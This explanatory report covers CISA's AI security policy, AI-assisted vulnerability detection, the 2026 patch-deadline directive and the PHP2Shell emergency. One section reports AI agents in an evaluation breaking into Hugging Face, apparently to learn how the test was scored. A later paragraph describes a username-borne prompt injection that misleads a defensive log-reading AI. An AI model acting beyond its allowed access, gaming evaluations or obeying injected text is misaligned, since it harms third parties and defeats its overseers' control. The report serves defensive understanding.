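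In 2023 CISA expected to play "a key role" in managing AI risks to infrastructure, but by November 2026 its place in AI policy had shrunk. The White House had its own AI task force, and CISA was missing from public discussions of it, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026). The agency may have been involved privately. Experts told Geller that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. JCDC.AI had been meant to provide that kind of cooperation.

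### An attack that no one ordered

CISA's three categories of AI security had no obvious place for an AI system that attacks someone without instructions from a human attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

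The attack on Hugging Face was not adversarial use as CISA meant it, because no criminal or foreign government had used the agents to carry it out. Securing AI-enabled systems is a closer match, but CISA explained that category as protecting AI from attackers, whereas AI agents carried out this attack.

Stamos had come close to predicting the problem at the 2023 hearing, where he warned in written testimony of malware that "operates free of human direction" and chooses its own way through a network. But he expected criminals to create it. CISA's roadmap had borrowed the executive order's definition of red teaming, which includes looking for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors." A good test might therefore reveal that a model was inclined to break into other people's computers, but the roadmap had no plan for an attack that began during the test.

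Much of CISA's ordinary advice would still help the victim of such an attack, because an AI agent needs a way in just as a human hacker does. But the victim would also need to reach the developer quickly and get the agents shut down. JCDC.AI would have been a natural place to arrange that in advance, since it was supposed to bring AI companies and infrastructure operators together.

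## What did Goldstein expect AI to do for cyber defense?

Goldstein expected AI to help defenders find intruders and software flaws faster, but he thought they could lose that advantage if their own AI systems were insecure. He described the benefits most clearly at a House cybersecurity subcommittee hearing on October 25, 2023, five days before President Biden signed his executive order on AI.

### "Really bullish"

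Goldstein said at the hearing that CISA was focused on managing AI's risks but was also "really bullish on the benefits," according to the transcript published by the House Committee on Homeland Security. He named three uses: detecting attackers' activity, finding vulnerabilities "more at scale," and giving analysts tools that would let them do "more of the work that only humans can do." He did not explain how any of these would work. His prepared statement did not mention AI, and he was answering Representative Eric Swalwell, who had first raised the subject with the other witness, White House official Christopher DeRusha.

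To detect intruders, an AI system learns what is normal for each account from records of who logs in to a network, which programs run and where data goes. It then flags unusual activity. Suppose an accountant's account logs in at 3 a.m. and uses a standard administrator's tool to copy a file of passwords. A scanner that looks for malicious code would find nothing, because the tool is legitimate. The Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon uses legitimate tools in this way.

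The difficulty is false alarms. If a system examines 10 million log entries a day and wrongly flags only one in every 10,000 harmless entries, it produces about 1,000 false alarms a day. Even if it catches all 10 entries that an intruder left, about 99 percent of its warnings are wrong, and someone has to check them.

Finding vulnerabilities at scale can mean looking for known flaws or finding ones that nobody has reported. Looking for known flaws is easier, and CISA already did it across the civilian agencies by comparing the software on each machine with a list. To find unreported flaws, an AI model can read a program's code, look for places where the programmer may have forgotten a check, write an input to exploit the mistake, and run it to see what happens. If the attack fails, the model tries another. Many copies can work on different programs at once.

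The third use would help with the false alarms. An analyst who receives a warning may have to collect recent logins to the flagged machine, find out whether other agencies have seen the same attacker, and write a report. An AI assistant could gather the evidence and draft the report, and the analyst would decide whether the evidence justifies disconnecting, for example, a department's payroll server.

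### The data behind the analysis

These uses work better if the relevant data is in one place. At the same hearing, Goldstein described the Cyber Analytics and Data System (CADS), which CISA was building for that purpose. CISA had long relied on EINSTEIN, a set of sensors that monitor traffic on federal networks. By 2023 the agency also had vulnerability scans, reports from companies, and data from monitoring software on individual computers. It had bought more than 1.2 million licenses for that software since 2021. CADS would take in all this data, analyze it automatically and give the results to CISA's teams.

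For example, a computer in one department might contact an unfamiliar website at night, which means little by itself. But CADS might show that computers in three other departments contacted the same site within the hour, and that a security company had linked it to Russian intelligence. An analyst would then have good reason to investigate all four departments. Goldstein said the system would identify risks "that previously would have been invisible to us."

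He described CADS in terms of automation and analytics, without mentioning AI, so it was at most a foundation for the AI uses he named later in the hearing. Its prospects were also unclear. Subcommittee chairman Andrew Garbarino asked in writing about its schedule and cost, and Swalwell asked what technology CISA would need to buy for it. The committee had received no answers when it published the hearing record.

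### Repairing old code

Five weeks later, at the event where he called "patch faster, fix faster" a failed model, Goldstein also expressed hope that AI could help find and fix vulnerabilities in legacy code, discover hackers' methods and write secure code, according to CyberScoop's paraphrase.

This fits his criticism of patching. If a maker uses AI to remove a flaw before it sells a product, the customer has nothing to patch. Old code is a good candidate for this because much of it is not written in a memory-safe language, and the people who understood it may have retired. A model could translate one component at a time into Rust, then run the old and new versions on the same inputs to check that they behave the same way. But such tests can miss rare cases, and the maker would still have to get the new version to customers.

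### Why the advantage is fragile

Goldstein thought defenders could lose their lead. At the Cyber Initiatives Group summit, he called the balance "very fragile" because adversaries would keep developing their own abilities, The Cipher Brief reported. He said defenders could also squander their advantage "if we don't design and deploy AI systems themselves securely."

His reported remarks do not go much further, but there are good reasons to agree with him. Unlike most attackers, a software maker has the source code, can test a product before release, and can protect every customer with one repair. But attackers can use similar models, and finding a flaw is quicker than fixing it everywhere. If each of the 102 civilian agencies independently had a 99 percent chance of installing an update in time, the chance that all of them would do so is 0.99^102, or about 36 percent. An attacker willing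 to target any agency would therefore have about a 64 percent chance of finding one that hadn't installed it in time.

A repair can even help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the flaw was. If AI shortens that work from weeks to hours, customers have less time to install the update.

Attackers can also target the defensive AI. An intruder could choose a username that contains an instruction to treat the login as routine maintenance. An AI tool that reads the logs might follow it, for the same reason an email assistant might follow an instruction in a message. If the tool can also disconnect machines, the intruder might get it to disconnect the wrong ones.

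### CISA's test of the tools

CISA tested one of Goldstein's three uses for AI while he was still in office. Biden's order required a pilot on using AI to find and fix flaws in government systems, and CISA's roadmap had made the agency's own use of AI its first line of effort. From late 2023 to early 2024, the agency examined whether detection products with AI worked better than those without it, according to CISA's *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection*.

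The team focused on newer products, such as those built on large language models, and considered only tools available by December 31, 2023. It chose a task with a testable definition of accuracy and a service that CISA already offered. It then tried the tools in a controlled environment, where it could check results against known answers, and in security assessments of federal networks, to see whether the tools worked in messier conditions.

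The results were modest, and CISA concluded that AI was best used to supplement existing tools. Analysts sometimes needed substantial time to learn a new product that might bring only a negligible improvement, and some tools behaved unpredictably, which was hard to troubleshoot. CISA's report went to the White House on July 26, 2024, a month after Goldstein left.

The public summary has no accuracy figures, product names or number of networks tested, so outsiders cannot tell how far the tools fell short. It reports findings only about detection, although the order also asked about repair. The findings are also dated, because the pilot tested products from 2023. By 2026, AI models could find ways to exploit flaws that human experts had dismissed as harmless, and could link several flaws into one attack.

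### The government's response in 2026

President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI security directs CISA to help expand AI-enabled defensive tools and to give others access to them, including frontier models (the most capable ones) where appropriate, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The intended users include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, the kind of small organizations that Goldstein thought could not keep up with attackers.

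The order also asks companies to submit new models for government testing 30 days before release. Smalley, in *CISA directive for AI executive order to be released this week*, reported that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days and that CISA would be among those vetting the models. Early access could let the government learn which flaws a new model can find and warn software makers before attackers can use the model. Thirty days is a short time for makers to write patches and for customers to install them. It is hard to judge how well the arrangement works because the administration was refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

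CISA is also helping the Treasury Department set up a vulnerability clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. If AI tools send software makers thousands of reports, a central body could remove duplicates and put the dangerous flaws first. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, pointed out that agencies still run equipment so old that its makers have stopped supporting it. AI may find flaws in that equipment that nobody will repair, however well the reports are sorted.

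### New deadlines for agencies

BOD 26-04, the directive that CISA issued on June 10, is the most concrete part of the response. It sorts flaws by four yes-or-no questions, and the answers determine the deadlines below, according to *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* by CERT/CC, a security center at Carnegie Mellon University. "Total" control means that the attacker can take over the software completely or read everything on the system.

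| Exposed to the internet? | Can attackers automate it? | Attacker's control | Deadline if not in the KEV catalog | Deadline if in the KEV catalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
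| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

As the last row shows, agencies must now fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, even if no attack is known. This is an important change because the 2021 directive set deadlines only for flaws in the catalog. The check for intruders is also sensible, because an update does not remove an attacker who got in earlier.

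Agencies have until December 7, 2026, to adopt the deadlines. Lawyers at Wiley Rein called them "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), and noted that the guidance does not cover flaws with no available patch. Agencies may also struggle to answer the four questions, because CISA has published the necessary ratings for only 45.8 percent of listed vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. Agencies must assess the rest themselves.

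Starks (2026) reports in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* that more than 75 percent of civilian agencies missed the deadline in an earlier CISA directive, which covered cloud security. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general attributed this partly to CISA's lack of power to enforce its directives.

### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, this system was tested by two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on an estimated 70 percent of websites. The flaws, which researchers named PHP2Shell, let an attacker run commands on a server over the internet without a password. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reported that both were rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

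Someone had found the PHP flaws two years earlier. The nonprofit foundation that maintains PHP thought attackers could not use them and issued no fix, according to *美国CISA确认黑客已利用PHP高危漏洞进行攻击，要求联邦民事机构3日内完成系统修复* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Then researchers at the security company Calif used an AI model to find a way to exploit them.

Word leaked before a fix was ready, and PHP's maintainers rushed out emergency updates on October 21. Many people feared that attackers using AI would move faster than the updates. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

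Early reports of attacks were confusing. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dated the first attempts to October 17, but these may have been only failed probes. The security companies Sophos and Palo Alto Networks reported successful attacks and then retracted the claims, according to *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026). Working attack code was hard to write, though several experts had managed it by October 25.

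CISA added the flaws to its catalog the next evening, a Monday, and gave agencies until Thursday to install the fixes. It did not describe the attacks, and Greig noted that CISA counts failed attempts as "active exploitation." On October 28, Marcus Hutchins of the security company Expel described new evidence as "by far the highest quality confirmation" of attacks, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*. The same day, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that hackers linked to China had breached a network linked to the US government, and that attacks in four countries had compromised 24 firewalls. The attacks were serious, but far smaller than the mass attack people had feared.

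### Does AI make fast patching work?

The PHP case offers some support for the view that AI can make fast patching workable. Researchers working with AI found the danger, and the maintainers released a fix before anyone had confirmed a successful attack. Most site owners then had at least a few days to install it. AI could shorten the remaining steps by drafting the repair, testing it on a copy of a customer's website and finding every server that needs it.

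But the defenders were also lucky that the attack code was hard to write, which gave them several days. A better model may write it in an afternoon. PHP's maintainers had judged these two flaws harmless and left them alone, and AI proved that judgment wrong. Other software projects also have lists of bugs that seemed too difficult to exploit, and attackers can now use AI to go through those lists.

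CISA's new directive has a similar weakness. It lets agencies leave some flaws unfixed for 60 days or until the next major upgrade, partly because attackers cannot automate exploiting them. If a new model makes that automation possible, the flaw's rating immediately becomes wrong. The agency would then have to notice the change and reschedule the repair before an attacker exploited the flaw.

Customers' ability to install updates has not kept up with AI's ability to find flaws. Organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, according to Verizon figures cited by Tenable, which sells vulnerability management tools. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP when the emergency began. Some owners of affected products could not update them on their own, since a company that buys a firewall with PHP inside it usually has to wait for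 the maker's update.

Relying on customers to patch therefore looks more dangerous than it did in 2023, at least for organizations with few technical staff. Fast patching is more promising where one company can update a service for everyone, as a cloud provider can. The PHP emergency also supports Goldstein's hope for old code, because the maintainers could have prevented it by fixing the flaws when they first learned of them. IT之家 noted that projects like PHP have long lacked money for security audits. If AI makes audits cheap, these projects could find more flaws early, but they would still need people with time to check the results and release the repairs.
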